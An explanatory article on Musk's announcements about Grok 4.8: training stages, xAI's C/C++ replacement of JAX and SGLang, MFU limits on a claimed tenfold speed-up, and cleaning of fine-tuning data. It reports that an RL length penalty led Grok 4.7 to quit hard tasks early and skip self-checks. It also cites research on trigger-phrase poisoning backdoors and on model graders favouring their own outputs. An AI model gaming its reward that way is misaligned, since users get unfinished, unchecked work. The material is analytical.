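# Grok 4.8 and xAI's rewritten C++ software: what Musk announced in November 2026 and how to judge it

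## What Musk announced about Grok 4.8

Grok 4.8 is a large language model from xAI, the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded. Such models write text and computer code by predicting what should come next. In early November 2026, xAI had not yet released Grok 4.8, and most of what the public knows about it comes from Musk, who often posts about the company's work on X, his social network, while that work is still going on. On 10 November he posted that Grok 4.8 had moved into a new stage of training, that xAI had replaced two existing software packages with its own programs in C and C++, and that some customers would have the model within days.

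xAI became SpaceXAI in July 2026 in connection with its acquisition by SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). The combined company had listed its shares on the Nasdaq in June, in the largest initial public offering on record. By December the name SpaceX Super Intelligence was in use. Much of the press kept writing xAI, which is still the name most readers know.

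Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described it as a tool for coding and "agentic" work (multi-step jobs that a model does with little supervision) more than a consumer chatbot. It was the company's first release since going public and buying Cursor, a maker of AI coding software. Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August, and Grok 4.7 was out by late October. Musk has described Grok 4.8 as much larger than its predecessors, with 2.5 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned).

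### From pretraining to release

Turning raw data into a product takes four stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection of data, piece by piece. The resulting model can continue a document, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Next, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), engineers supply sample prompts with good answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program. A scoring system grades the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The last stage is release, when the company runs the finished model on servers where customers can use it, sometimes starting with a small group.

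Grok 4.6 went through the stages in this order, by SiliconANGLE's account: an initial training run, then SFT, then RL.

The later stages are smaller than pretraining, but they can delay a release. Musk had promised Grok 4.7 for 12 September 2026 but put it off by some days, long after pretraining had finished. IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026) reported that the likely cause was an RL setting that penalised long answers too heavily. The model had learned to give up early on hard tasks and to skip careful checks of its own work.

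### The claims of 10 November

Two press accounts report the substance of Musk's posts. The Chinese technology site 快科技 (MyDrivers in English) published the fuller one, *2.5万亿参数 马斯克再谈Grok 4.8大模型* (2026), the same day. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) followed on 11 November. Both paraphrase Musk, one in Chinese and one in English, so the points on which they agree are more reliable than the exact wording of either.

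On the stage of training they agree completely. Pretraining was over, and RL was under way.

They also agree that xAI had dropped JAX and SGLang and written its own replacements in C and C++ for RL and for inference (running a trained model to produce output). JAX is Google's library for numerical computing. Engineers write programs in Python, a convenient language, and JAX compiles them for the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. SGLang is an open-source engine for running large language models for many users at once. C and C++ are older languages that give programmers more direct control over memory and hardware, but they require more work and leave more room for mistakes.

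The announcement about RL mentions an inference engine because RL alternates between two jobs. The model first produces a great many attempts, which is inference, and the training program then adjusts the parameters based on the scores. Usually an engine like SGLang produces the attempts and a library like JAX does the adjusting, so a company that wants its own software for the whole loop has to replace both. According to 快科技, Musk said that xAI rewrote the entire RL and inference stack from scratch, meaning all the layers of software between a model's mathematics and the chips.

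Only EconoTimes reported that xAI had made extensive revisions to the fine-tuning (SFT) dataset. It did not specify how much of the dataset changed, or whether xAI deleted bad examples, rewrote them or added new ones.

Musk also explained why the model was late. 快科技, which had expected it at the end of October, gives the extra time spent rewriting the software as the only cause. EconoTimes calls the rewrite one reason development took longer but names no others. The work on the SFT data, which the article mentions right after the rewrite, is an obvious candidate, but EconoTimes does not say that Musk linked it to the delay.

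Musk said evaluation scores were going up as RL proceeded. Developers commonly save copies of a model at intervals during RL and run each copy on a fixed set of test tasks to see whether the training is helping. Neither account names a test or gives a number. 快科技 recalls Musk saying earlier that Grok's developers would never tune the model to do well on public leaderboards, because he regards that as cheating. The site adds that this would also be a convenient excuse if the scores turned out badly.

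Musk called Grok 4.8 very different from Grok 4.7, or in EconoTimes' words "a major departure" from it, but he played down its quality as of 10 November. EconoTimes reports that the model's current state "does not impress him", while 快科技 reports more mildly that it is not yet stunning. The model was still partway through RL, and Musk expected it to change. According to 快科技, he said that xAI was now rebuilding the foundations properly and predicted that the result would become something special.

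Musk also said that Grok 4.8 would not match Anthropic's Opus 5.5, 快科技 reports. He said Grok 5 would beat it, which he expected to happen within two to three months, or by about February 2027. IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026) reports that on 14 September he told X users that Grok 4.7 was roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 5.0 and that Grok 4.8 would be clearly better. Grok 4.9, he said, might then reach the class of the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. By his account on both dates, Grok 4.8 would fall somewhere between Opus 5.0 and Opus 5.5.

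Finally, Musk promised that Grok Bot users would start to get the model later that week, in what 快科技 calls a soft release and EconoTimes calls limited access. Grok Bot is xAI's agent product, which does customers' tasks on its own cloud computer. xAI launched it as an early beta on 11 August 2026, according to Basenor's *Grok in August 2026* (2026). 10 November was a Tuesday, so "later this week" meant by Sunday the 15th.

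This timing is a little odd given the statement that RL was still going on. If both were true, Bot users would receive either a copy saved in the middle of RL or a model whose RL had ended only days before. Neither would be improper, since a developer can stop RL whenever the results seem good enough, or release one copy while it trains another and swap the better one in later. But a test of the model in its first week might measure a version that xAI was about to replace.

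### What "finished training" means

On 14 September, IT之家 reported in a headline that Grok 4.8 would complete its training that week. The article included Musk's description of a 2.5-trillion-parameter model trained on an all-new C++ software stack. Eight weeks later, in November, the same model was in training, so anyone who had followed it since the summer might reasonably have supposed that something had gone badly wrong or that xAI had started again.

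The phrase has two meanings, though. Engineers often use "training" for pretraining alone and call everything after it post-training, the term 快科技 uses for RL. In this narrow sense, a model has finished training once it has been through its large collection of text, even if months of work remain. In the wider sense, training is any process that changes the model's parameters. SFT and RL both do this, so a model in RL is still in training, and its abilities and habits are still changing. A newspaper reader will nearly always assume the wider sense and picture a product about to ship.

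In September, Musk said that Grok 4.8 would finish training that week and start RL, according to IT之家. Since RL was to start when training finished, he must have meant pretraining by "training".

He had used the word in the same way before. In May 2026 he said that V9-Medium, a base model with 1.5 trillion parameters, had completed training, although fine-tuning and RL were still to be done. IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026) reported this and identified V9-Medium as the probable basis of Grok 4.5, which came out on 8 July, five to ten weeks after he said training was complete. The same article, published in July, reported that a model with 2 trillion parameters would complete its "initial training" the following week, which again can only mean pretraining.

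(Version numbers are no safer than the verbs. The July article calls the 2-trillion-parameter model Grok 4.6. 快科技, writing in November, gives Grok 4.6 the same 1.5 trillion parameters as Grok 4.5 and puts Grok 4.7 at about 2.1 trillion. Probably the model that Musk was describing in July reached customers as Grok 4.7.)

EconoTimes gives the precise description of Grok 4.8 on 10 November. Pretraining was over and RL had begun, but training in the ordinary sense was not finished. The September and November statements do not contradict each other on this point.

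They still leave a gap in the timeline. If pretraining had ended in the week of 14 September and RL had followed at once, as Musk forecast, RL would have been running for about seven weeks by 10 November. EconoTimes wrote that the model "had entered" RL, which suggests a more recent start. Pretraining may have overrun, or it may have ended on time and the model then waited while xAI revised the SFT data and wrote the new RL software. RL may also have begun in September on the old software and moved to the new programs later. Musk's stated reason for the delay best fits a wait between pretraining and RL, because rewriting the software for RL and inference would delay RL but not pretraining. This is a guess, however, because neither account of the November posts gives a date for the end of pretraining or the start of RL.

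The two statements also differ on what the new software was for. In September Musk was talking about a C++ stack on which xAI was training the model, which was then in pretraining. In November he was talking about RL and inference. According to Tesla North's *SpaceX Ditches Python* (2026), he had spoken as early as May of replacing JAX with software much closer to the hardware, though he then had Grok 5 in mind. These statements concern three different jobs (pretraining, RL and inference) and do not amount to a single claim that xAI rewrote everything. Evidence that the new programs handle one job well would not show that they handle the others.

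### What would confirm each claim

On 29 November, outsiders still had little information with which to check Musk's claims. Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from an IT consultancy, listed Grok 4.8 that day as still in reported beta testing, with no public model ID, price, benchmark result or release date. The table lists each of Musk's claims with the kind of evidence that would confirm it. A model card, mentioned in the first row, is a document a developer publishes about a model's abilities, limits and safety tests.

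| Musk's claim | Evidence that would confirm it |
|---|---|
| Pretraining is over and RL is under way | A model card or technical report that dates each stage |
| C and C++ programs have replaced JAX and SGLang for RL and inference | Published code, or a technical description with speeds for the old and new software on the same model and chips |
| xAI extensively revised the SFT data | An account of what xAI removed, rewrote or added, with results for the same pretrained model after fine-tuning on the old data and on the new |
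| The rewrite helped to delay the model | Dated engineering records that show which work had to wait for the new software |
| Evaluation scores are rising | Scores on named tests from several points in the RL run, with the test settings held constant |
| Grok 4.8 is very different from Grok 4.7 | Independent tests of both models on the same tasks, and details of how their design and data differ |
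| The model has 2.5 trillion parameters | Published weights, or a specification of the model's architecture |
| Bot users get access in the week of 10 November | A dated notice from xAI, or a Grok 4.8 label inside Grok Bot that several users report independently |

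## Replacing JAX for training

In May 2026, Musk announced the first replacement for part of xAI's software, a C program for training new models that might run large jobs more than ten times as fast as JAX. Whether a gain of that size is possible depends on how JAX uses the chips and how much of their speed xAI was leaving unused.

### How a JAX program reaches the chips

Large models train on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do thousands of small calculations at once. An engineer using JAX writes a Python function for one training step. The function takes the model's parameters and a batch of text and returns slightly improved parameters.

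Before the first step, JAX traces this function by running the Python code once with placeholders, which have a size and a number format but no values, and recording every operation as a graph. JAX programs pass all their data in and out explicitly so that the trace can capture a whole step, according to *JAX*, a glossary entry from SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies AI chips and software. JAX also uses the recorded operations to work out the gradients, which show how to change each parameter, so engineers don't have to derive them by hand.

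XLA, Google's compiler, then turns the graph into kernels, small programs that run on the GPU. It merges neighbouring operations so that the GPU does not have to write intermediate results to memory and read them back, and it chooses where to store each array. For big matrix multiplications, which make up most of the arithmetic, it often uses kernels that Nvidia has already written.

A model of this size does not fit on one chip, so engineers also mark how to divide each array among many chips, and the compiler adds the necessary communication between them. Engineers can give each group of chips a full copy of the model and different text (data parallelism), split single matrices between chips (tensor parallelism), or assign successive layers to successive groups (pipeline parallelism). In a mixture-of-experts model, each token, or piece of text, passes through only a few of many sub-networks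 called experts, and engineers can also place different experts on different chips. Grok-1, xAI's first public model, sent each token through two of its eight experts, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Grok (xAI)*.

Once the model is compiled, Python has little left to do. At each step it starts the compiled program again, which takes milliseconds, while the step itself may keep the chips busy for a second or more. Python can usually queue the next step before the chips finish. Ditching Python, the subject of Tesla North's headline about SpaceX, would therefore save little time at this stage. Python matters more in preparing data and when a job starts, since tracing and compiling a large model can take many minutes. Even there, xAI did not rely on Python alone, since its original stack combined JAX with Rust, a fast low-level language, for the infrastructure where speed mattered most.

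### Where the time goes

A modern GPU can calculate much faster than it can fetch numbers. Nvidia's current generation performs roughly 2.5 quadrillion operations a second at 16-bit precision and reads roughly 8 trillion bytes a second from memory, so it has to perform about 310 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. Adding two arrays takes far fewer operations per byte. Multiplying by a matrix of parameters can reach 310 if the chip uses each parameter for many tokens every time it fetches it. A 16-bit parameter occupies two bytes and takes part in two operations per token (a multiplication and an addition), so the chip needs to process about 310 tokens each time it reads the matrix.

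Ceramic, a company with its own training stack, gives a similar threshold of 256 tokens and explains why it is hard to reach with mixture-of-experts models. In its example, each expert receives only one token in 32, so a batch large enough for an ordinary model gives every expert too few tokens.

Chips also lose time to communication. Copies of a model that have processed different text must combine their gradients before they continue training, and tokens must travel to the chips that hold their experts and back. Ceramic puts the network traffic of expert parallelism at eight times that of tensor parallelism. Good software sends this data while the chips calculate something else, but the calculation has to last at least as long as the transfer to hide the whole delay.

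Chips also sit idle because of the order of the work. In a pipeline, the last group of chips waits for the first piece of the batch to reach it, and the first group runs out of work before the others finish. With *p* stages and a batch cut into *m* pieces, the simplest schedule leaves each chip idle for (*p* − 1)/(*m* + *p* − 1) of the time, or 19% for 16 stages and 64 pieces. Better schedules and larger batches reduce the idle time.

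Finally, a compiler's kernels can be slower than those a specialist would write. LMSYS (2026), the group behind SGLang, measured the difference on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Its engineers were running a mixture-of-experts model in JAX. Each layer scattered tokens over 32 devices, ran the experts and gathered the results. Replacing these operations with one hand-written kernel that moved data while it calculated cut the time for the mixture-of-experts part of reading a prompt from 5.16 to 2.42 milliseconds. The test measured inference, but training uses the same operations.

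Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) combines all these losses into one number. FLOPs are floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that make up training. MFU is the number of operations per second that the model's mathematics requires, divided by the number the chips could perform at their peak. If the software calculates something twice to save memory, the second calculation does not count. An MFU of 40% means training runs at 40% of the speed of a perfect program on perfect hardware.

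### The tenfold claim of May 2026

Musk wrote that SpaceX had "almost finished writing V1.0" of an in-house training stack in C, according to a copy of his post that appears on the forum Hacker News. The stack would map exactly onto 220,000 GB300s, Nvidia's current-generation chips, with network cards that carry 800 gigabits a second. It would make heavy use of pipeline parallelism and get as close as possible to "bare metal", with few general-purpose layers between the program and the hardware. Musk put the "potential" improvement over JAX for large training runs at "over an order of magnitude". He gave no measurement, and he could hardly have had one from a full-sized run because the software was still unfinished.

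The MFU of the old software sets a limit on such a claim. Let a training run require *C* operations on *G* chips, each with a peak speed of *P* operations per second, and let *U* be the MFU. The run takes

*T* = *C* / (*G* × *P* × *U*)

If *C*, *G* and *P* stay the same, only *U* can change, so the speed-up is the new MFU divided by the old. Since MFU cannot exceed 100%, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/*U*, where *U* is the old MFU. A developer that starts at 40% can gain at most a factor of 2.5. A tenfold gain requires a starting MFU of 10% or less. A developer that starts at 10% would have to reach 100%, while one that starts at 4% would need only 40%, which is good but not exceptional.

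The ways round this limit change *C* or *P*. One is to calculate with fewer bits, which raises the chips' peak speed. gentic.news, a site that publishes machine-written summaries, reports that Nvidia's 4-bit format made training 1.8 times as fast as an 8-bit format on its Blackwell chips, with no reported loss of accuracy for models of up to 70 billion parameters. That test ran in JAX. Another way is to redesign the model to suit the chip. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel, the firm's founder, argues that the largest gains come from adjusting model, kernels and chips together, and cites how DeepSeek shaped its experts for Nvidia's Hopper chips. If Musk's tenfold figure includes gains like these, xAI could get much of it without replacing JAX.

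According to Tesla North, Musk said in follow-up posts that the stack also contained a little C++, and that an inference stack in C would come next, to run RL on the same block of chips. Given his later statements, the May posts look like the start of a single programme that xAI finished in parts.

| Date in 2026 | Job | Language | Intended for | Status at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Large training runs | C with a little C++ | Grok 5 | Version 1.0 almost finished |
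| 14 September | Training, meaning pretraining | C++ | Grok 4.8 | In use |
| 10 November | RL and inference | C and C++ | Grok 4.8 | In use |

On this reading, xAI used the training stack for Grok 4.8 instead of waiting for Grok 5, then built the second part that Musk had promised. Musk may simply have been speaking loosely when he switched from C to C++. But he has never said whether the September stack is the one he described in May, or whether it handled all of Grok 4.8's pretraining.

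Musk also hasn't listed the layers of software that xAI replaced. Google Cloud's *Building production AI on Cloud TPUs with JAX* describes JAX itself, the XLA compiler and separate libraries for defining the model, updating its parameters, saving its state during a run (Orbax) and feeding it data in a reproducible order (Grain). A company that stops using JAX has to replace or adapt each of these. The description "written in C" also doesn't establish who wrote the kernels. A C program can use the same Nvidia libraries as XLA for matrix multiplication. The most time-consuming part of the arithmetic would then run as fast as before, and any gain would have to come from scheduling, communication and the smaller kernels.

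### How low was xAI's starting point?

The figure that would make Musk's claim possible comes from SemiAnalysis, which wrote in a post on X after his announcement that xAI's JAX stack "reportedly" had an MFU lower than 10%. PulseAugur's *xAI's Grok framework replaces NVIDIA JAX GPUs for major customer* reproduces the beginning of the post under a machine-written summary. The summary wrongly treats "JAX GPUs" as a kind of hardware and suggests that xAI may be reconsidering its choice of chips, but xAI dropped a piece of software and kept the Nvidia chips. A second machine-written article, gentic.news' *xAI Drops JAX, Builds Custom C Training Framework After <10% MFU*, states the figure as fact in its headline, although it notes further down that nobody has verified it. Neither article is independent evidence, because both rely on the SemiAnalysis post, which does not name its source.

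A similar figure is better documented. The Information reported that xAI's MFU had been about 11% in recent weeks, according to a person who had seen the data in an internal memo, which Business Insider had reported on earlier. A researcher at a rival company called the rate appallingly low. SemiAnalysis may have rounded down the figure from the same memo, or it may have had a separate source for a particular run. The difference matters because an MFU of 11% caps the gain at 9.1 times, which is enough to rule out a gain of more than tenfold.

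It is also unclear what the 11% is an average of. The Information attributes low utilisation partly to researchers working in bursts, which leaves chips idle while they study results. That describes how busy the whole fleet is, rather than how efficient one training run is. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* treats MFU as the share of chips in use, but a cluster can have every chip working and still have an MFU of 11%. An anonymous commenter on Hacker News objected to this confusion and added that a low figure would be unsurprising if xAI was doing a lot of RL. This is a fair point, because during RL the chips spend much of their time generating text token by token, which requires a lot of memory traffic for little arithmetic. If the memo averaged over such work, the MFU of xAI's pretraining runs was probably higher than 11%, and a new pretraining stack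 had less room to improve it.

JAX may not have been the main cause of xAI's low GPU utilization. Machine Heart's *Musk's 550K Nvidia GPUs Achieve Only 11% Utilization* attributes part of the loss to coordination, because idle periods accumulate as a system grows from a few thousand chips to several hundred thousand. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1, its first large data centre in Memphis, to its others. In a job that uses different kinds of chip, the fast ones wait for the slow ones, and changing the programming language can't remove delays caused by the distance between buildings. The new stack is meant for one uniform block of GB300s, where JAX would probably also run better than on the old mixture. If xAI ever compares the old software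 on the old clusters with the new software on the new one, the result will be weak evidence about the effect of C, because the hardware changed too.

The developers of JAX seem not to have responded publicly to the figure. They have some stake in it, since Nvidia's own JAX team had concentrated on xAI for two years, according to a gentic.news report relaying SemiAnalysis. In a short talk at the MLSys conference, Google (2026) described a trade-off between the XLA compiler, which automates the work, and Pallas, which lets programmers write kernels by hand within JAX, and spoke of pushing performance "beyond high-level frameworks". Google was speaking generally and did not mention xAI, but it was conceding that the compiler alone does not always get the most out of a chip.

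### What other developers reach

The most recent and highest figure is more than 80% MFU on Nvidia's B200 chips, which Costello (2026) wrote that Ceramic had demonstrated. *xAI and 10X Training*, published on 29 May 2026 in response to Musk's announcement, also states that several cloud and chip companies had tested Ceramic's software. Ceramic is advertising a product, and Costello does not give the size of the model or the number of chips, so the figure does not show what a developer could expect on 200,000 of them. The rival researcher quoted by The Information thought most of xAI's competitors struggled to exceed 40%.

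Older technical reports broadly support the researcher. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports an MFU of 38% to 43% for its largest model on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. ByteDance's *MegaScale* (2024) reports 55% for a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs. Google's *PaLM* (2022), which introduced MFU, reports 46% on 6,144 TPUs. Wccftech's figures of 43% for Meta and 46% for Google match the Llama 3 and PaLM runs, so they probably come from single, carefully tuned jobs, although the article treats them as company-wide averages.

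Google trained PaLM with JAX, so JAX can reach a respectable MFU, at least on the chips Google designed it for. An MFU of 10% therefore cannot be inherent to the library.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, did not state an MFU for its V3 model of December 2024, but its technical report gives enough data to estimate it. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours for 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each token. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, each chip performed about 340 trillion useful operations a second. That is 35% of the chip's 16-bit peak but only 17% of its 8-bit peak, and DeepSeek used 8-bit precision for most of its matrix multiplications. The same run can therefore look ordinary or poor depending on which peak is used. Nobody has said which one xAI's memo used. If it was the 8-bit peak, xAI's 11% would be 22% on the scale Meta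 used.

Developers can also raise MFU without training any better. Ceramic warns that if "the big boss" cares about MFU, engineers will enlarge the batch. Larger batches raise MFU because they make the matrices bigger and the messages less frequent, and fill a pipeline more evenly. But the model updates its parameters fewer times for the same amount of text, and beyond a certain batch size it learns less from each token. xAI should care about how many days it takes to reach a given quality, and about MFU only as a means to that.

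### What a higher MFU would save

An example with assumed figures shows what is at stake. xAI has not published any of these numbers for Grok 4.8. Suppose that a model has 100 billion active parameters, the ones that each token actually passes through, and that it trains on 50 trillion tokens. (The training data of Grok 4.5 contained more than ten trillion text tokens, by the company's own summary.) Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the software works out the gradients. With *N* active parameters and *D* tokens, the total is

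*C* = 6*ND* = 6 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵ operations

This leaves out a smaller term for attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. Suppose also that the company has 100,000 GPUs, each with a peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 2.5 × 10²⁰ together. A program that kept every GPU at its peak would need 120,000 seconds, or about 33 hours.

| MFU | Training time | Speed-up over 10% |
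|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.9 days | 1 |
| 20% | 6.9 days | 2 |
| 40% | 3.5 days | 4 |
| 80% | 1.7 days | 8 |

Going from 10% to 40% would be a fine achievement. It would save a little over ten days, or 25 million GPU-hours, worth $50 million at an assumed price of two dollars an hour. But ten days is short compared with the time spent on the rewrite, which was nearly finished in May and which Musk was still giving as a reason for delay in November. A single run of this size would not justify the wait. The rewrite makes sense if xAI expects to use it for many runs, including much larger ones, or if the old software could not have run on 220,000 chips at all.

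### The alternatives to a rewrite

xAI could have kept JAX and tuned it. This would have preserved years of working code, and the obvious remedies (better splits of the work, larger matrices, lower precision) do not depend on the language. Against this stands the reported failure of Nvidia's specialists to fix the problem in two years. JAX also has far fewer users on GPUs than PyTorch, the Python library that most AI researchers use, so fewer people outside the company have met and solved the same problems.

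Moving to PyTorch with Megatron, Nvidia's software for splitting large models across GPUs, would have addressed the second complaint. Nvidia maintains Megatron for its own chips, and it already supports the pipeline and expert parallelism that xAI needs. But a general tool leaves some performance unused. ByteDance got its 55% by modifying Megatron, and reported a gain of about a third over the original. xAI would also have had to port every model and depend on another company's priorities.

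A third option is to replace only the slow kernels and the communication code. LMSYS did this inside JAX and halved the time taken by the operation it was working on. DeepSeek went further with V3. Its engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each GPU for communication, wrote parts of the communication code in PTX (a low-level language close to the GPU's machine code), and designed a pipeline schedule that ran most of the communication at the same time as computation. They wrote low-level code where they were losing time but kept a more convenient language elsewhere. The libraries for matrix multiplication and communication that DeepSeek published in early 2025, for example, have Python interfaces.

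The full rewrite offers control over everything, including the order in which 220,000 chips calculate and send data. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote the best-known demonstration that this is possible, *llm.c* (2024). It trains GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, in plain C and CUDA, Nvidia's language for kernels, and is small enough for one person to read. In Karpathy's own comparison it was about 7% faster than PyTorch, which suggests that the language contributes little when the older software already runs well. Karpathy also had to write by hand the gradient calculations that JAX and PyTorch derive automatically. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and *llm.c* doesn't show whether a rewrite would work on hundreds of thousands of chips.

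For most companies the third course looks best, since it captures much of the gain with much less risk. xAI has a stronger case than most for a full rewrite, because it has one very large block of identical chips and, if the reports are right, a very poor starting point. AI coding tools strengthen the case further. SemiAnalysis wrote, somewhat mockingly, that xAI would "rather vibe code" its framework with Grok Build, the company's own coding agent. (To vibe code is to describe a program to an AI and accept what it writes without much inspection.) There is no mention of this in Musk's May post or in the accounts of his November posts, so how much of the stack an AI wrote is unknown. The Grok Build model came out in May 2026, the same month Musk called the stack almost finished, so if it wrote much of version 1.0, xAI must have been using it before release.

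Replacing JAX is less reckless than it sounds. AI agents do best when they can test their work automatically, and a rewrite comes with an excellent test, since its output can be checked against the old program's for any input. Speed is also easy to measure. Agents could try thousands of kernels overnight and keep the fastest one that passes, though it could still have errors that the tests don't cover.

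### How a rewrite goes wrong

The worst errors in training software don't cause a crash. If a kernel drops one term from a gradient, or reads a number just before another chip has finished writing it, the model keeps learning slightly less well than it should, and the engineers may blame the data. DeepSeek found an error of this kind in the hardware. When its chips multiplied 8-bit matrices, they added up the products with too few digits, and in a test with sums of 4,096 terms the largest relative error was nearly 2%. To correct this, DeepSeek moved the partial sums into a more precise format at regular intervals.

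Training software must also recover quickly from failures, a requirement that is perhaps easy to underestimate. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a job on 220,000 GPUs would stop every 14 minutes, and software that needs ten minutes to restart would spend most of its time restarting. Newer chips need not be more reliable. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) treats the unreliability of Nvidia's GB200 systems as a separate cost of training. A mature stack saves the model's state often, replaces broken machines from a reserve and continues with the right batch of data. Developers of new software must build all this again, and a program that maps exactly onto a fixed set of chips is harder to keep running when one of them fails. MFU figures often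 leave out these losses because developers tend to measure MFU while everything is running.

Research may also slow down. In JAX, a researcher can try a new kind of layer in a few lines, because the library derives the gradients and the compiler produces the kernels. In C, a person or an AI agent has to write the layer, its gradients and its kernels. xAI could let researchers keep using JAX for small experiments and use the C stack for large runs, but it would then have to maintain two programs and make sure they give the same results.

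To check that the two programs agree, engineers first load the same parameters into both, run one training step on the same batch, and compare the outputs and gradients layer by layer. Karpathy's *llm.c* includes a test like this against PyTorch, followed by several training steps in which the losses, which measure how badly the model predicts the text, must match. The numbers will not be identical, because computers round after each addition and the two programs add in different orders. Engineers can learn how large a harmless difference is by running the old software at a higher precision and measuring how much its results change.

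Small differences can add up, so the team next runs a longer comparison. It trains the same modest-sized model on both stacks, with the same data in the same order, and checks whether the losses diverge. DeepSeek used this method to compare 8-bit with 16-bit training and found that the losses stayed within 0.25% of each other. The team can also take a large model halfway through a run, continue it on both stacks for a few thousand steps, and then shut off some machines to see whether the new software recovers to the same point. For RL, the team also compares the training software with the inference software, since the two must assign the same probabilities to the same text.

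Some faults, however, appear only at full scale, such as those caused by network congestion or rare hardware errors. xAI cannot find these by comparing against the old stack, because it has no trustworthy JAX run on 220,000 GB300s. Its engineers can only predict the loss from a series of smaller runs and investigate if the large run's loss is higher than predicted.

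## Cleaning the fine-tuning data, and the feedback loop

Faster software doesn't fix bad training data, so xAI's revision of its supervised fine-tuning data matters as well as its new software. EconoTimes calls the changes extensive, and they may have altered the tone of the answers or the opinions in them as well as removing errors.

The software is still the only cause Musk is reported to have given for the delay. In December he said that rewriting it had taken about six to eight months, according to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). That much work could by itself delay a model by several weeks. The rewrite and the data revision need different people, so they may also have happened at the same time, in which case revising the data may have added no delay.

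### How a model learns from examples

In SFT, the training program feeds each prompt and its answer to the model as one text, and at each position the model gives a probability for every possible next token. The loss counts only the tokens of the answer. For a prompt *x* and an answer with tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₜ, where *t* is the length of the answer, it is

*L* = −(1/*t*) × [log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)]

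The model reads the prompt but does not learn to write prompts. The same rule applies to data for agents, where an example is often a trajectory, the record of a whole task with the model's reasoning, its commands and their results. Engineers usually leave the results out of the loss so that the model learns to issue commands rather than invent their output.

The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. If the answer contains a false date or a careless command, training makes that date or command more likely. Training also pushes hardest on the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability. The push on the model's score for each token in the answer is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. A token given a probability of 90% gets a push of 0.1, and one given 1% gets 0.99, about ten times as much. A bad example that goes against what the model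 learned in pretraining therefore has more influence than its length suggests.

SFT sets are also small. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on two passes through 1.5 million examples, which contain very little text compared with its pretraining data. A few thousand examples that all make the same mistake may be most of the model's training on how to handle a certain kind of request, and RL then starts from the behavior it learned from them.

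*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) reports that about 250 documents hidden in pretraining data were enough to teach models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This held for every model tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The documents taught the models a rule because they were chosen to agree with one another. Ordinary mistakes don't agree in this way, so even a thousand of them mostly pull a model in different directions.

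### A cleaning procedure, step by step

Cleaning usually begins with removing duplicates, because every later step costs money per example. Exact copies are easy to find. To find near-copies, a program splits each text into overlapping runs of words and compares the sets of runs. The similarity of two texts is the number of distinct runs found in both divided by the number found in at least one, and the program might drop one of the pair if the similarity exceeds 0.8. Duplicates give an example extra weight in training, so an error that appears fifty times counts fifty times.

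Engineers then run automatic checks where they can. They run code against tests, compare final maths answers with known solutions, and put formal proofs through a proof checker. These checks are the most reliable part of the procedure, but a program can pass weak tests and still fail on a user's input, and a correct final answer can come from two mistakes that cancel out.

People or models have to grade the rest, such as advice, summaries, explanations and the style of an answer. Suppose a company has a million examples, of which 5% are bad. Its grader catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. These figures are assumptions, as xAI has published none. The last column shows the results with a second grader that has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first.

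| | Before grading | After one grader | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good examples kept | 950,000 | 855,000 | 769,500 |
| Bad examples kept | 50,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Bad share of the set | 5% | 1.2% | 0.3% |

One grader misses 10,000 bad examples and rejects 135,000, of which 95,000 (70%) were good. The company could have people review the rejected examples instead of deleting them, but at three minutes each that would take 6,750 hours. Graders are also more likely to reject good answers that are long, unusual or hard to follow, and some of those are the most useful for training a strong model.

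The second column of survivors also depends heavily on the two graders being independent. If both are copies of one model, they will mostly miss the same things, and the second pass will find little. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models tend to score their own writing above other text that people judge equally good. A model is therefore a particularly poor choice to grade its own answers.

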